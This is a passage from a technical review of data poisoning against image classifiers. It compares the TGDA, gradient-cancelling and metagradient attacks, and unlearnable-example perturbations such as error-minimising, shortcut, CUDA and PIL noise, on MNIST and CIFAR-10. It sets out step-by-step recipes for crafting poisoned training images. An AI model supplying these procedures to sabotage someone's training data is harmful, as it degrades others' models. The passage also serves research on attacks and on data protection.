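The losses are in percentage points, and a negative number means that accuracy rose. All five attacks reduce the accuracy of logistic regression, but only the last, which the next part explains, has much effect on the two neural networks.

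Min-max avoids the two-level problem by having the attacker maximise the victim's training loss. But the attacker can raise that loss simply by adding images that are hard to classify, without making the network mislabel clean images. The improved version also requires the poisoned images to have a low loss under some bad set of weights, which were taken from a model trained on flipped labels. Neural networks resist flipped labels well, so such weights are hard to obtain.

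Back-gradient was also slow because it crafts poisoned images one at a time. The victim's training set had 42,000 MNIST images, so a 3% share meant crafting 1,260 images, which took 2,153 hours, or about 1.7 hours each. With 1,000 training images, the attacker would need only 30 poisoned ones, and the running time would matter much less.

The small training sets also made the early attacks look stronger than they were. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Lu and colleagues enlarged the training set while keeping the poisoning ratio at 3%, and both the back-gradient attack and the 2012 attack weakened. This is probably because a hundred clean images leave the boundary between two classes poorly determined, so a few well-placed poisoned images can shift it, while thousands of clean images hold it in place. Dilution can't be the reason, because the number of poisoned images grew in proportion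 to the training set.

### Total gradient descent ascent

Lu and colleagues designed total gradient descent ascent (TGDA) to work on full datasets. It uses the derivative given above, which they call the total derivative, without computing the Hessian itself. Instead, the standard conjugate gradient method finds H⁻¹∇L from a series of products of H with a vector, each of which takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

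The second idea is to use a small network to make the poisoned images. This generator takes a clean image and its label and returns a changed image. The attacker adjusts the generator's weights rather than individual pixels, so one update changes all the poisoned images together. The running time therefore doesn't depend on how many images the attacker wants. For CIFAR-10, the generator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then expands it.

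The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Split the clean training images into 70% for the victim's training set and 30% for the held-out set V. For CIFAR-10 this gives 35,000 and 15,000 images.
2. Train the victim's network on the clean training set and record its test accuracy. Separately, train the generator to reproduce clean images as they are.
3. Feed a number of training images equal to 3% of the set into the generator. Its outputs are the first version of the poison.
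4. Compute the total derivative of the held-out loss with respect to the generator's weights, and take one step that raises this loss.
5. Train a working copy of the victim's network for 20 steps on the clean and poisoned images.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for 200 epochs.
7. Discard the working copy, train a new network from scratch on the clean and poisoned images with the settings of step 2, and record its test accuracy.

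The total derivative formula assumes that the victim's weights are at a minimum, which is only roughly true of a network partway through an attack. Earlier researchers found that applying the formula once, as an influence function does, gives inaccurate predictions for neural networks. TGDA applies it in many small steps and trains the working copy between them, which probably keeps the errors from building up.

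Lu and colleagues tested several of these choices on MNIST. When they left out step 5, so that the attacker never saw the victim respond, the fully connected network lost 0.02 points of accuracy instead of 1.50. With 20 attacker steps for each victim step, it lost 1.71 points, but the computation took ten times as long. Without the generator's initial training, the convolutional network lost 0.41 points instead of 1.11, and the poisoned images no longer looked like digits from the dataset. With the victim as leader and the attacker as follower, the convolutional network lost only 0.47 points.

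On CIFAR-10, again at a 3% ratio, the losses in percentage points were:

| Attack | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Error-minimising noise | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| MetaPoison | 1.13 | 2.05 |
| TGDA | 4.29 | 5.54 |

TGDA's lead is far larger than the variation between its runs, which was under 0.1 points for both networks.

The comparison with MetaPoison is less fair than it looks, because Huang and colleagues designed that method in 2020 for targeted attacks, in which one particular picture gets the wrong label. MetaPoison simulates only two training steps ahead and averages over 24 networks. Lu and colleagues gave it a new objective for their test, so the 2.05 points measure how well an adapted targeted attack works. Error-minimising noise, a method for making a whole dataset unlearnable, has almost no effect when the perturbed images are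 a small addition to clean ones, because the network can learn from the clean images instead.

Running TGDA directly on ResNet-18 required too much computation, so Lu and colleagues divided the dataset into eight parts and attacked each part on a separate graphics processor. The 5.54-point loss therefore comes from eight separately optimised sets of poisoned images. Optimising them jointly might reduce accuracy further, but nobody seems to have tried it.

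### Gradient cancelling

TGDA changes the victim's weights a lot but lowers accuracy only a little. On MNIST, the poisoned convolutional network's weights differed from the clean ones by 74% of their original size, and accuracy fell by 1.11 points. Lu and colleagues compared this with a method by Sun and colleagues (2020) that overwrites the weights directly, without using training data. Changing the same network's weights by 50% in a direction chosen to do harm lowered accuracy by 24.78 points. Much worse weights therefore exist closer to the clean ones, which left the question of whether poisoned images could steer training towards them.

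Gradient cancelling, their 2023 attack, starts from such weights and works backwards:

1. Train the victim's network on clean data.
2. Corrupt its weights directly to get the target parameters w.
3. Compute g(μ), the average gradient of the clean training images at w.
4. Take a random sample of clean images as the starting point for the poison, and compute their average gradient g(ν) at w.
5. Change the pixels to reduce ½‖g(μ) + ε g(ν)‖², the squared length of the gradient that remains after adding the two. The labels stay as they are.
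6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with the changed images, for 1,000 epochs.
7. Train a new network from scratch on the clean and poisoned images.

If the expression in step 5 reaches zero, the poison meets the cancelling condition described earlier. Because the target weights stay fixed, the attacker can craft the poison without retraining the victim's network or inverting a Hessian. Each update takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient calculation.

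Lu and colleagues chose each target from a series of candidates they had corrupted to different degrees. Heavier corruption makes a target more damaging but raises the threshold τ, the amount of poison needed to reach it. They kept the candidates for which gradient cancelling could reduce the expression in step 5 to less than a tenth of its starting value when the ratio was close to τ. They then picked the one that reduced accuracy on held-out images the most.

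The table gives the resulting accuracy losses in percentage points after retraining. The last column is the accuracy loss of a network whose weights are exactly the target parameters.

| Model and dataset | 3% ratio | 10% ratio | 100% ratio | Ratio equal to τ | Target parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 69.66 (115%) | 70.87 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 19.05 (248%) | 20.03 |
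| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 23.77 (98%) | 24.78 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 19.98 (129%) | 21.69 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 22.79 (108%) | 24.77 |

At a 3% poisoning ratio, ResNet-18's error rate rises from 5.05% to 18.78%, which is 63% of the increase that the target parameters would cause. Adding more poison has diminishing returns, since going from 3% to 10% raises the error rate by another 2.67 percentage points, and going from 10% to 100% raises it by only 1.93 more.

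Gradient cancelling has the largest advantage over TGDA when the share of poisoned images is small. At a 3% ratio, it lowers ResNet-18's accuracy by 8.19 points more than TGDA does, but at 100% the difference is 1.12 points. On TinyImageNet at 3%, TGDA lowers ResNet-34's accuracy by 4.42 points, about a third of the loss from gradient cancelling.

Lu and colleagues also adapted gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues had introduced in 2021 for targeted attacks. The method starts from the clean network's weights and searches for poisoned images whose gradient points in the same direction as one that would make the network worse. Because only the direction has to match, the poisoned images' gradient may be too weak. The attack also doesn't aim for a particular set of weights. At a 3% ratio, it lowered accuracy by 6.01 points on ResNet-18 and 5.53 on ResNet-34. Both drops are slightly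 larger than TGDA's, and the calculation is considerably simpler.

### How much depends on the target

How much accuracy gradient cancelling can remove depends largely on the choice of target parameters. If retraining reaches the target parameters exactly, the retrained model has the same accuracy as a model with those parameters. With the chosen target, ResNet-18 should therefore lose at most about 21.69 points, however many images the attacker adds. A better target might allow larger losses at every poisoning ratio.

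An experiment on MNIST separates the effect of the target from that of the method. Lu and colleagues used the weights of networks that TGDA had poisoned at a 100% ratio as targets for gradient cancelling. At a 3% ratio, this lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.98 points, a little less than TGDA's own 1.11. With directly corrupted weights as the target, the drop was 9.55 points. Nearly all of the improvement on this network therefore came from the more damaging target.

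The main experiments probably did not use the most damaging targets. Lu and colleagues also ran the attack with the halved targets mentioned earlier, which have a lower threshold τ. On MNIST at a 3% ratio, the accuracy loss rose from 22.97 to 44.11 points for logistic regression, from 6.10 to 9.29 for the fully connected network, and from 9.55 to 12.03 for the convolutional network. They do not report this test for the two ResNets.

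In an experiment in their appendix, which limited the corruption to a tenth of the weights' size, random changes lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 27.13 points. The supposedly harmful direction lowered it by only 0.44 points, although one would expect it to do more damage than random changes. Random corruption might therefore produce damaging target weights with little change to the original ones, but this result does not show whether poisoned images could steer training to them.

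Poisoning can also reduce accuracy by more than the target weights would. With the halved target and a 100% ratio, logistic regression lost 79.55 points, compared with 70.87 at the target itself. Training had evidently stopped at other weights that happened to be worse. So 21.69 points is a good guide to how much accuracy this target can make ResNet-18 lose, but it doesn't rule out larger losses.

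### Pixel values outside the valid range

A more serious concern is that the method in step 5 can push pixel values outside the range that an image file can store. An attacker could use such images only by supplying the data as raw numbers to a victim who doesn't check them, not by posting pictures online for a scraper to collect.

Clipping the poison to the valid range weakens the attack at a 3% ratio too, as it did at the higher ratios discussed earlier. Lu and colleagues measured these losses on MNIST, in percentage points:

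| Model | Without clipping | With clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.79 | 11.28 |
| Fully connected network | 6.10 | 3.25 |
| Small convolutional network | 9.55 | 5.87 |

(The first figure appears as 22.97 in the main results.) The MNIST losses in the main results were measured without clipping. An attacker limited to real image files should therefore expect to reduce the convolutional network's accuracy by 5.87 points if the victim applies no outlier filter such as Sever. This is still about five times the loss TGDA caused on the same network.

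For CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, Lu and colleagues give only one set of accuracy losses and don't say whether they clipped the images. If they didn't, valid images would presumably cause smaller losses than the reported 13.73 and 13.22 points. On MNIST, clipping reduced the losses of the two neural networks to 53% and 61% of their original size. The same proportions would give ResNet-18 a loss of 7 to 8.5 points, but clipping may have quite a different effect with colour photographs and deeper networks.

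Whether poisoned images are added to the clean ones or replace some of them makes almost no difference at this ratio. In a variant of the MNIST experiment, Lu and colleagues replaced a random 3% of the clean images with poisoned ones. The convolutional network's accuracy loss rose from 9.55 to 9.62 points, and logistic regression's rose from 22.97 to 23.10. An attacker who could choose which clean images to remove might gain more.

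### What the attacker has to know and compute

Both Waterloo attacks assume the training-only attacker described earlier, who has everything except the test data. In TGDA, the attacker uses this knowledge to train the working copy. In gradient cancelling, the attacker needs the network design to define the target parameters and the clean data to compute g(μ). Someone with a similar collection of images could estimate g(μ), though presumably less accurately. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions may not always be realistic. The losses above are therefore for a well-informed attacker, and may be smaller for one who has to use a surrogate model.

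TGDA took 162 hours on eight graphics processors for ResNet-18, or about 1,300 processor-hours, on cards that were already several years old. A company or a state could easily afford that much computing, though a prankster probably could not. Gradient cancelling removes the most computationally demanding step, repeatedly solving for H⁻¹∇L, so a well-informed attacker's main remaining difficulties are finding a good target and getting the images into the dataset.

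### Re-tests and attacks since 2024

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) contains the only independent test of gradient cancelling in the later work discussed here. It describes gradient cancelling as the best previous attack of its kind, but reports that the attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 92% to 91%, compared with the 13.73-point loss reported by the Waterloo group. The later network was less accurate to begin with (92% against 94.95%), but a different network or training schedule would need to have a very large effect to explain the gap. Pixel values could also be part of the explanation, if the Waterloo images were not clipped and the later ones were. Until someone reproduces the original loss with valid images, it is best treated as one group's result in one set-up.

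The new attack by Engstrom and colleagues lowered accuracy from 92% to 78%. The attacker could change both the pixels and the labels of 1,000 of the 40,000 training images, or 2.5%. This setting is different because the attacker alters existing images instead of adding new ones, and doesn't have to keep their labels. The Waterloo replacement test suggests that losing a few clean images makes little difference, but the freedom to choose labels may matter more.

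Their attack extends the idea behind back-gradient to an entire training run. A metagradient is the derivative of the final result of training with respect to a choice made beforehand, in this case the pixels and labels of the poisoned examples. To compute it exactly, the attacker has to go through all the training steps in reverse order, which normally means storing the network's state at every step. Engstrom and colleagues store only a few states and recompute the others by rerunning parts of the training with the same image order and random choices. For 1,000 training steps, the simplest version keeps about 20 states in memory at a time and takes roughly as much computation as 11 training runs.

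The total derivative in TGDA describes how a minimum shifts when the data change. A metagradient instead follows the steps that training takes, so it doesn't require training to have reached a minimum. But Engstrom and colleagues found that metagradients were often infinite and generally of little use for ordinary training routines, because a tiny change in the data can change the course of training. They modified the training routine so that its outcome would change more smoothly with the data. A 14-point loss of accuracy under such a routine is strong evidence that earlier attacks did much less damage than was possible, but a victim who trains in the ordinary way might lose less.

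*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) reports a more extreme result, that a poison share as low as 1% can reduce neural networks on CIFAR-10 to the level of random guessing. At every training step, the attacker sees the network's current weights and adds newly made images to the batch that the victim is about to use.

The attacker first computes the gradient that would do the most harm at that moment. One option is a gradient that reverses the victim's step, so that training raises the loss. At a 1% share, this requires the poisoned images' average gradient to point opposite to the clean images' average gradient and be more than 99 times as long. The attacker doesn't see the clean images in the batch, so they estimate the clean gradient from a separate sample of similar data. They then search for images whose gradient is as close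 as possible to the harmful gradient, using a technique that others had developed to reconstruct private training pictures from gradients.

This is the same cancelling condition as in the 2023 attack, but the attacker enforces it at each step instead of once at a distant target, so the victim's network cannot recover by training further on clean images. Bouaziz and colleagues kept pixels within the valid range in what they call their strongest result, so that result does not depend on impossible pixel values. They acknowledge that the attack requires far more contact between attacker and victim than data poisoning normally does. It could apply to federated learning, where many participants help train a shared model and receive its current weights, but someone who only posts pictures on a website does not have that access.

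Neither of these results shows a larger accuracy loss on a deep network from images that an attacker prepares once and adds to an unmodified training set. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) studies attacks under those conditions, but its victims train only a small classifier on top of an existing network.

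## Experiments that alter every training image

At a 3% poison ratio, adding images with error-minimising noise lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.19 points. When such noise covers every training image, accuracy falls by about 75 points, because the model has no clean images left to learn from. Most papers limit the noise to 8/255 per pixel.

Most designers of these perturbations want to protect data, so they succeed when a network trained on that data is useless. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) cite a company that collected more than three billion face images for commercial recognition models without asking for consent. Zhang and colleagues point to several pending lawsuits in which creators and publishers allege that their pictures were used for training without authorisation.

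### Error-minimising noise

A network changes its weights only in response to its errors. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, reasoned that if noise already brings the loss on an image close to zero, training has almost nothing left to correct and the network learns little from the picture. They looked for the perturbations δ and weights w that

minimise the average of L(x + δ, y; w) over both w and δ, with |δ| ≤ 8/255 for every pixel value.

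In the added-data attacks, the attacker chooses data to raise a loss and the victim trains to lower one. Here the perturbations and the weights are both chosen to lower the same loss. That loss doesn't include clean test images, so the attack reduces test accuracy only as a by-product.

The sample-wise version works as follows:

1. Take a ResNet-18 with random weights as the surrogate, and train it on ten batches of images with their current perturbations.
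2. Hold the weights fixed and go through the whole training set. Move the pixels of each image 20 times, by 0.8/255 each time, in the direction that lowers the loss. Clip the total change to 8/255.
3. Measure the surrogate's error rate on the perturbed images, and return to step 1 until it is below 1%.

Step 1 has to be short because, with long training, the surrogate would learn to recognise the objects, and the loss would be low even without the noise.

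In the class-wise version, the procedure goes through the images one at a time, updating the shared pattern of each image's class by a single step, and stops at an error rate of 10%. Huang and colleagues made the ten patterns from a fifth of the training images, then added the patterns to all 50,000 images. This took about 10% as long as an ordinary training run, compared with 60% for the sample-wise version.

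They then trained new networks on the perturbed images for 60 epochs. ResNet-18's test accuracy fell from 94.77% to 19.93% with sample-wise noise and from 94.95% to 16.42% with class-wise noise.

Random noise, tested as a control, did little harm when each image had its own, as one would expect. More surprisingly, using a single unoptimised random pattern for each class also kept the network from learning anything useful, at least after about the 15th epoch. A victim could avoid this effect by stopping training early, whereas error-minimising noise remained effective throughout training.

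### Adversarial examples as training data

An adversarial example is an image with a small change that makes a trained network misclassify it. The attacker makes one by keeping the network's weights fixed and changing the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. Huang and colleagues also tested this error-maximising noise, using 20 steps per image, and found that networks trained on the altered images performed well on clean images.

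Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, found the opposite. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10, then altered each image over 250 steps to raise the network's loss on it, including random augmentation in the calculation. The images kept their true labels. In a second, "class-targeted" version, they assigned each class a fixed wrong class and moved its images towards that class, for instance all dogs towards "cat". Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, attribute the disagreement with the earlier result to the larger number of steps, though the augmentation may also have contributed.

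The table gives the test accuracy of new ResNet-18s trained on these images.

| Training images | Pixel bound | Test accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 94.56% | – |
| Random noise | 8/255 | 90.52% | 4.04 |
| Error-maximising | 4/255 | 40.14% | 54.42 |
| Error-maximising, class-targeted | 4/255 | 23.79% | 70.77 |
| Error-maximising | 8/255 | 6.25% | 88.31 |
| Error-maximising, class-targeted | 8/255 | 7.25% | 87.31 |

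Random noise within the same bound lowers accuracy by only 4 points, so nearly all of the damage comes from the direction of the changes rather than their size. At 8/255, accuracy falls below the 10% expected from guessing with both versions.

Fowl and colleagues explained this result by testing the victim's network on clean copies of its training images. It classified 99.99% of the perturbed images correctly, but only 6.16% of the clean ones. When they had perturbed dog images towards "cat", the network labelled clean cats as dogs. It had apparently learned to associate the faint cat features in the perturbed dog images with the label "dog".

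To test this, they relabelled each perturbed image with the class the surrogate gave it, so a dog moved towards "cat" entered the training set as a cat. Test accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%, even though to a person most of the labels were now wrong. To check whether the surrogate's labels alone could explain the rise, they also trained a network on house-number pictures from SVHN that the surrogate had labelled. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was far lower. The perturbations therefore contain information about CIFAR-10's classes, which the original poisoned set pairs with the wrong labels.

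If a network trained on protected pictures consistently calls cats dogs, the person who scraped them could use a few clean, labelled images to find the pattern and rename the outputs. Liu and colleagues argue that accuracy close to random guessing is a better sign of protection than the lowest possible accuracy, because a network can score below chance and still have learned useful features. Researchers working on unlearnable examples are split between these two goals, so a loss of 88 points doesn't necessarily protect pictures better than a loss of 80.

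### The shortcut account

Error-minimising and error-maximising noise push the loss in opposite directions, yet both ruin the network. Yu and colleagues looked for a property that the two kinds of noise share. They labelled each perturbation with the class of its image, then trained a linear classifier on the perturbations alone. The classifier fitted the labels of error-minimising noise and class-targeted error-maximising noise with 100% accuracy, and those of untargeted error-maximising noise with 91.5%. The same kind of classifier reached 49.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images.

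This was unexpected for sample-wise noise, because Huang and colleagues had assumed that noise made separately for each image has no explicit connection with the label. They had explained its effect differently from that of class-wise noise. The connection presumably arises because all images share one surrogate. A change that lowers the surrogate's loss on one dog image will tend to lower its loss on others, and the surrogate then trains on those changes and reinforces them.

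A linearly separable pattern can serve as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training set but is absent or uninformative at test time. Shortcuts also occur without an attacker. Earlier researchers found that a network trained on photographs of cows on grass failed to recognise cows when the grass was absent. A short calculation makes it plausible that a network would rely on a pattern too faint for people to see rather than on the object itself.

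A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and vary between pictures with a standard deviation of 0.25. A change of 8/255, or 0.031, is then only an eighth of the normal variation in any one value. But a classifier can add up evidence from all of them. Let p be a pattern with an entry of +8/255 or −8/255 for each value, and measure how strongly an image x matches it by the projection

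⟨x, p⟩ / ‖p‖.

Adding the pattern p to an image raises the image's projection onto the direction of p by the length of p, which is (8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74. If the pixel values were independent, the projections of clean images would have a standard deviation of 0.25, the same as a single pixel value. The shift would then be about seven standard deviations, large enough for a linear classifier to detect the pattern with almost no errors.

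Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are strongly correlated, so the size of the shift relative to the natural variation between pictures depends on the pattern. A pattern that brightens the whole picture by 8/255 has the same length of 1.74. But if the average brightness of pictures varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, the projection onto this pattern would have a standard deviation of 5.5, and the shift would be only about 0.3 standard deviations. For random signs, the effects of the correlations cancel on average, so seven standard deviations remains a good estimate. This fits the puzzling result that random class-wise patterns are enough to disrupt training.

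The shortcut also slows further learning. With the usual loss function, the gradient with respect to the correct class's score is q − 1, where q is the probability the network gives to the correct label. For an untrained network with ten classes, q is about 0.1, so the gradient has a size of about 0.9. Once the network has found the pattern and q has risen to 0.99, the size is 0.01, and the training signal for learning what a dog looks like is about 90 times weaker. The network can't use the pattern at test time because the test images don't contain it.

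An experiment by Huang and colleagues allows a rough check of these numbers. They restricted class-wise noise to a square patch, placed at a random position in each image, and trained a ResNet-18 on the altered images. The last column gives the result of the calculation above for the number of values in the patch.

| Patch size in pixels | Test accuracy | Largest shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
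| 8 × 8 | 87.23% | 1.7 |
| 16 × 16 | 19.19% | 3.5 |
| 24 × 24 | 26.42% | 5.2 |
| 32 × 32 (whole image) | 16.42% | 7.0 |

A patch that shifts the image by less than two standard deviations does little damage. Accuracy collapses somewhere between two and three and a half standard deviations, and beyond that, a larger patch doesn't reliably do more harm. These figures are rough, because the calculation ignores that the network first has to find the patch.

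### Patterns made without a network

If shortcuts are enough, an attacker can make them without a surrogate model. Yu and colleagues generated patterns from random numbers. They placed each class's centre at a corner of a high-dimensional cube, drew a random point near that centre for each image in the class, and enlarged the result to the size of the image. They report that the patterns are as effective as earlier attacks and take seconds to generate for ImageNet, compared with dozens of hours for those attacks.

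These patterns are limited to a total length of 1 instead of a maximum change per pixel. By the calculation above, a length of 1 corresponds to a shift of four standard deviations. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, it changes each by 4.6/255. The total change allowed is therefore smaller than that of a full 8/255 pattern, though single pixels may change by more than 8/255.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues introduced autoregressive noise in 2022, with the same limit on length. In such noise, every value is a fixed weighted sum of values before it. Take the rule "the previous value minus the one before that". Starting from 3 and 5, it gives

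3, 5, 2, −3, −5, −2, 3, …

and starting from 1 and 4, it gives

1, 4, 3, −1, −4, −3, 1, …

In both sequences, any three neighbouring values a, b and c satisfy a − b + c = 0, even though the sequences look unrelated. Each class gets its own rule and each image its own random starting values. A convolutional network can easily detect the rule, because a small filter with the weights 1, −1 and 1 gives zero everywhere along the sequence.

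In CUDA (convolution-based unlearnable datasets), Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) passed all images of a class through one small random filter instead of adding noise. For CIFAR-10, the filter has 3 × 3 weights. One weight, in a random position, is 1, and the other eight are random numbers between 0 and 0.3. The filter slightly blurs every image in the class and usually shifts it by one pixel. The network can learn to recognise the blur instead of the object.

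Two later papers, *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* and *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (Huang, Styborski and colleagues, 2024), presented new methods and re-tested these earlier ones on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The table shows test accuracies after standard training. Robust error-minimising noise comes from *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022), which changes the 2021 method to minimise the adversarial training loss. The generation times come from Liu and colleagues.

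| Perturbation | Limit on the change | Liu and colleagues | Yi Huang and colleagues | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.45% | 93.86% | – |
| Error-minimising | 8/255 per value | 24.82% | 32.53% | 28 minutes |
| Robust error-minimising | 8/255 per value | 23.24% | 18.91% | 15 hours |
| Error-maximising | 8/255 per value | 19.11% | 12.45% | 11 hours |
| Linearly separable | Total length 1 | 23.92% | 21.47% | 2.5 seconds |
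| Autoregressive | Total length 1 | 17.57% | 10.95% | 4 hours |
| CUDA | None | 24.74% | 21.89% | – |
| CUDA, clipped | 8/255 per value | 87.45% | – | 9 seconds |

Every method except clipped CUDA lowers the network's accuracy by between 61 and 83 points. The ranking within this range is much less certain. With error-minimising noise, accuracy was 19.93% in the original paper, 24.82% in one re-test and 32.53% in the other, so results for the same method differ by more than 12 points between laboratories. Both re-tests used 100 epochs and an initial learning rate of 0.1, while the original used 60 epochs and 0.025. Training details like these probably explain part of the spread.

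The two versions of CUDA differ far more. The original changes pixel values by 21.87/255 on average, nearly three times the most that the other pixel-bounded methods allow for any pixel. When Liu and colleagues clipped CUDA's changes to 8/255, the accuracy loss fell from 66.71 points to 4.00. The larger loss therefore depends on a much larger visible change, and the original version doesn't belong in a ranking with methods that keep to 8/255.

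### How well the shortcut account holds up

The synthetic patterns are strong evidence that a shortcut is enough to cause the accuracy loss. They contain no information from any trained network, yet they lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 67 to 72 points in the re-tests. Hanxun Huang and colleagues had already observed a similar effect with noise from a different dataset. They computed class-wise patterns on ImageNet photographs, matched the classes by appearance (ox for deer, zebra for horse), and added the patterns to CIFAR-10, which reduced accuracy to around 10%.

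Liu and colleagues tested this more directly by training a ResNet-18 on perturbed images and then adding randomly chosen training perturbations to clean test images. They counted a prediction as correct if it matched the perturbation's label rather than the picture's. This happened 99.52% of the time with autoregressive noise and 88.49% of the time with neural tangent generalisation attacks, which are based on a mathematical approximation of very wide networks.

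With robust error-minimising noise, however, the figure was only 17.97%, not far above chance. A network trained on this noise performs almost as badly on clean images as the others, but it evidently doesn't use the noise alone as a label. If it has learned a shortcut, that shortcut must depend on the noise and the original picture together.

The claim that the shortcut has to be linear is weaker still. Linear separability distinguishes these perturbations from ordinary pictures, but it doesn't predict which of them does more damage. Untargeted error-maximising noise was the least separable kind that Yu and colleagues tested, yet it reduced accuracy to 6.25% in the experiments of Fowl and colleagues. DeepConfuse, an older method that uses a generator network, is 100% separable but left accuracy at 31.10% in the same comparison.

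*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, 2023) argues that linear separability isn't even necessary for the poison to work, with autoregressive noise as a counterexample. In the example above, if 3, 5, 2, −3 follows the rule of a class, so does −3, −5, −2, 3. When starting values are as often negative as positive, both sequences are equally common in the class. If a linear classifier scores the first above some baseline for the class, it must score the second below that baseline by the same amount. A convolutional network can treat both alike, because its filter gives zero on each.

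So the account still holds in a broader form, in which the perturbation needs some regularity that is tied to the class and is easier for the network to learn than the object. A linear pattern is one of several such regularities. This version is harder to refute, because it is difficult to measure what is easier for a network to learn without training it.

The shortcut explanation also doesn't fully account for error-maximising noise. If a network learns an uninformative shortcut, its accuracy should fall to about 10%, the level of random guessing, once the pattern is gone. Accuracy was instead 6.25%, and it rose to 75.69% with changed labels, which shows that these perturbations carry features of other classes that also occur in clean test images. The perturbations therefore cause wrong predictions at test time as well as interfering with what the network learns during training. Both mechanisms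 may operate in the same images.

Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, propose an explanation based on the loss landscape, which is the training loss viewed as a surface over all possible weights. Where the surface is flat, changing the weights barely changes the loss, so training makes little progress. They measure this for the weights θ of one layer at a time, by finding the largest value of

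|L(θ + v) − L(θ)| over all changes v with a length of at most 0.05.

Networks trained on most kinds of unlearnable examples had lower values than networks trained on clean images, and the values fell further as training went on. Error-maximising noise was an exception, despite its large effect on accuracy. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that the noise is a conventional poisoning attack and doesn't make data truly unlearnable.

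The measurement is informative, but flatness may be a result of the shortcut rather than a rival explanation. Once a network finds an easy pattern, its training loss soon falls near zero on almost every image, and small changes to its weights will then often keep it there. To show that flatness comes first, researchers would have to change it without changing the shortcut.

In another experiment, which is easier to interpret, Ye and colleagues perturbed Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes, and trained one network on scene classification, keypoint detection, depth estimation and segmentation (dividing a picture into regions) together. The perturbations did little harm overall, and the pictures remained useful for tasks such as segmentation. This is roughly what the shortcut account predicts, since a pattern that marks a picture as "dog" doesn't indicate where the dog's outline is, and the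 network still has to use the picture itself to find it. Ye and colleagues, however, consider the result hard to reconcile with existing explanations. They also note that perturbations built on class features suit only classification. For a photographer, "unlearnable" therefore means hard to use for one kind of training, and the pictures may not be protected from a company that trains for another.

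### Two newer methods

Perturbation-Induced Linearization (PIL) turns the shortcut account into a recipe. Its only surrogate is a linear classifier, and the method has three steps:

1. Train the linear classifier on the clean images for 30 rounds.
2. For each image x with label y, find a perturbation δ within 8/255 that minimises 0.9 × A + 0.1 × B. A is the classifier's loss when it has to predict y from δ alone. B measures how far its prediction for x − δ is from giving all ten classes the same probability.
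3. Subtract δ from the image and publish the result.

Because the classifier is linear, its score for x − δ is its score for x minus its score for δ. If a picture of a dog scores 2 for "dog" and δ also scores 2, the published image scores 0 and has lost the simplest visual evidence for a dog. But the image now contains −δ, which is as closely tied to the label as δ was. A new network can learn that −δ means "dog", which is easier than learning the more complicated features left in the picture.

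PIL perturbations within the standard pixel bound reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.11% to 12.77%, which is close to chance. They did about as much damage as methods that take much longer. Generating them took 40.53 seconds, compared with 28 minutes for error-minimising noise and 11 hours for error-maximising noise on the same task. In the test with exchanged perturbations, the network's predictions matched the perturbation rather than the image 96.36% of the time.

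Liu and colleagues suggest that unlearnable examples work by making deep networks behave more like linear ones. They tested this indirectly with the fast gradient sign method, which attacks a trained network by moving every pixel of a test image by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. Because the method takes a single step, it works best where the loss rises in a nearly straight line. They trained one ResNet-18 on an equal mix of clean and PIL-perturbed images, and another on the clean half alone. A step of 1/255 lowered the first network's accuracy by 44.4 percentage points and the second's by 28.0. For all eight kinds of perturbation they tested, the network trained on the mixture lost more accuracy.

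The effect is consistent, but it is weak evidence that linearity causes the loss. Networks can be fragile for other reasons, and error-maximising noise trains the network to rely on the kind of faint feature that this attack changes. The increase in fragility also doesn't predict how much damage a method does. Self-ensemble protection, which computes its noise from several stages of a network's clean training, increased fragility least, by 9.60 points at 1/255, but left the lowest accuracy of all in the re-test, 8.94%. Neural tangent generalisation attacks increased fragility by 17.50 points and left the highest accuracy of these eight methods, 30.22%.

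The imperfect-restoration attack starts from CUDA and tries to reduce its blur. Yi Huang and colleagues explain CUDA's effect partly by showing that its filters change the direction of the gradient, so that a training step lowers the loss on clean images by less than it could. Almost any change to the training images does this, including harmless ones, so it can't by itself account for a collapse in accuracy. Their other, more specific point is that the largest weight usually sits in a different position in each class's filter, so the filters shift and blur each class's images differently. The network can use these differences to tell the classes apart.

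Their method tries to undo the blur but deliberately stops short of succeeding:

1. Pass all images of a class through a random CUDA filter.
2. Find a second filter of the same size that restores the original pixel values as closely as possible, by least squares over all images of the class.
3. Pass the filtered images through the second filter and publish the result.

For a 3 × 3 filter, the second step fits nine numbers per class, which should take very little computation. A filter this small generally can't reverse the first one exactly. It restores much of the sharpness but leaves fine, irregular traces that differ from class to class, and the network learns these traces.

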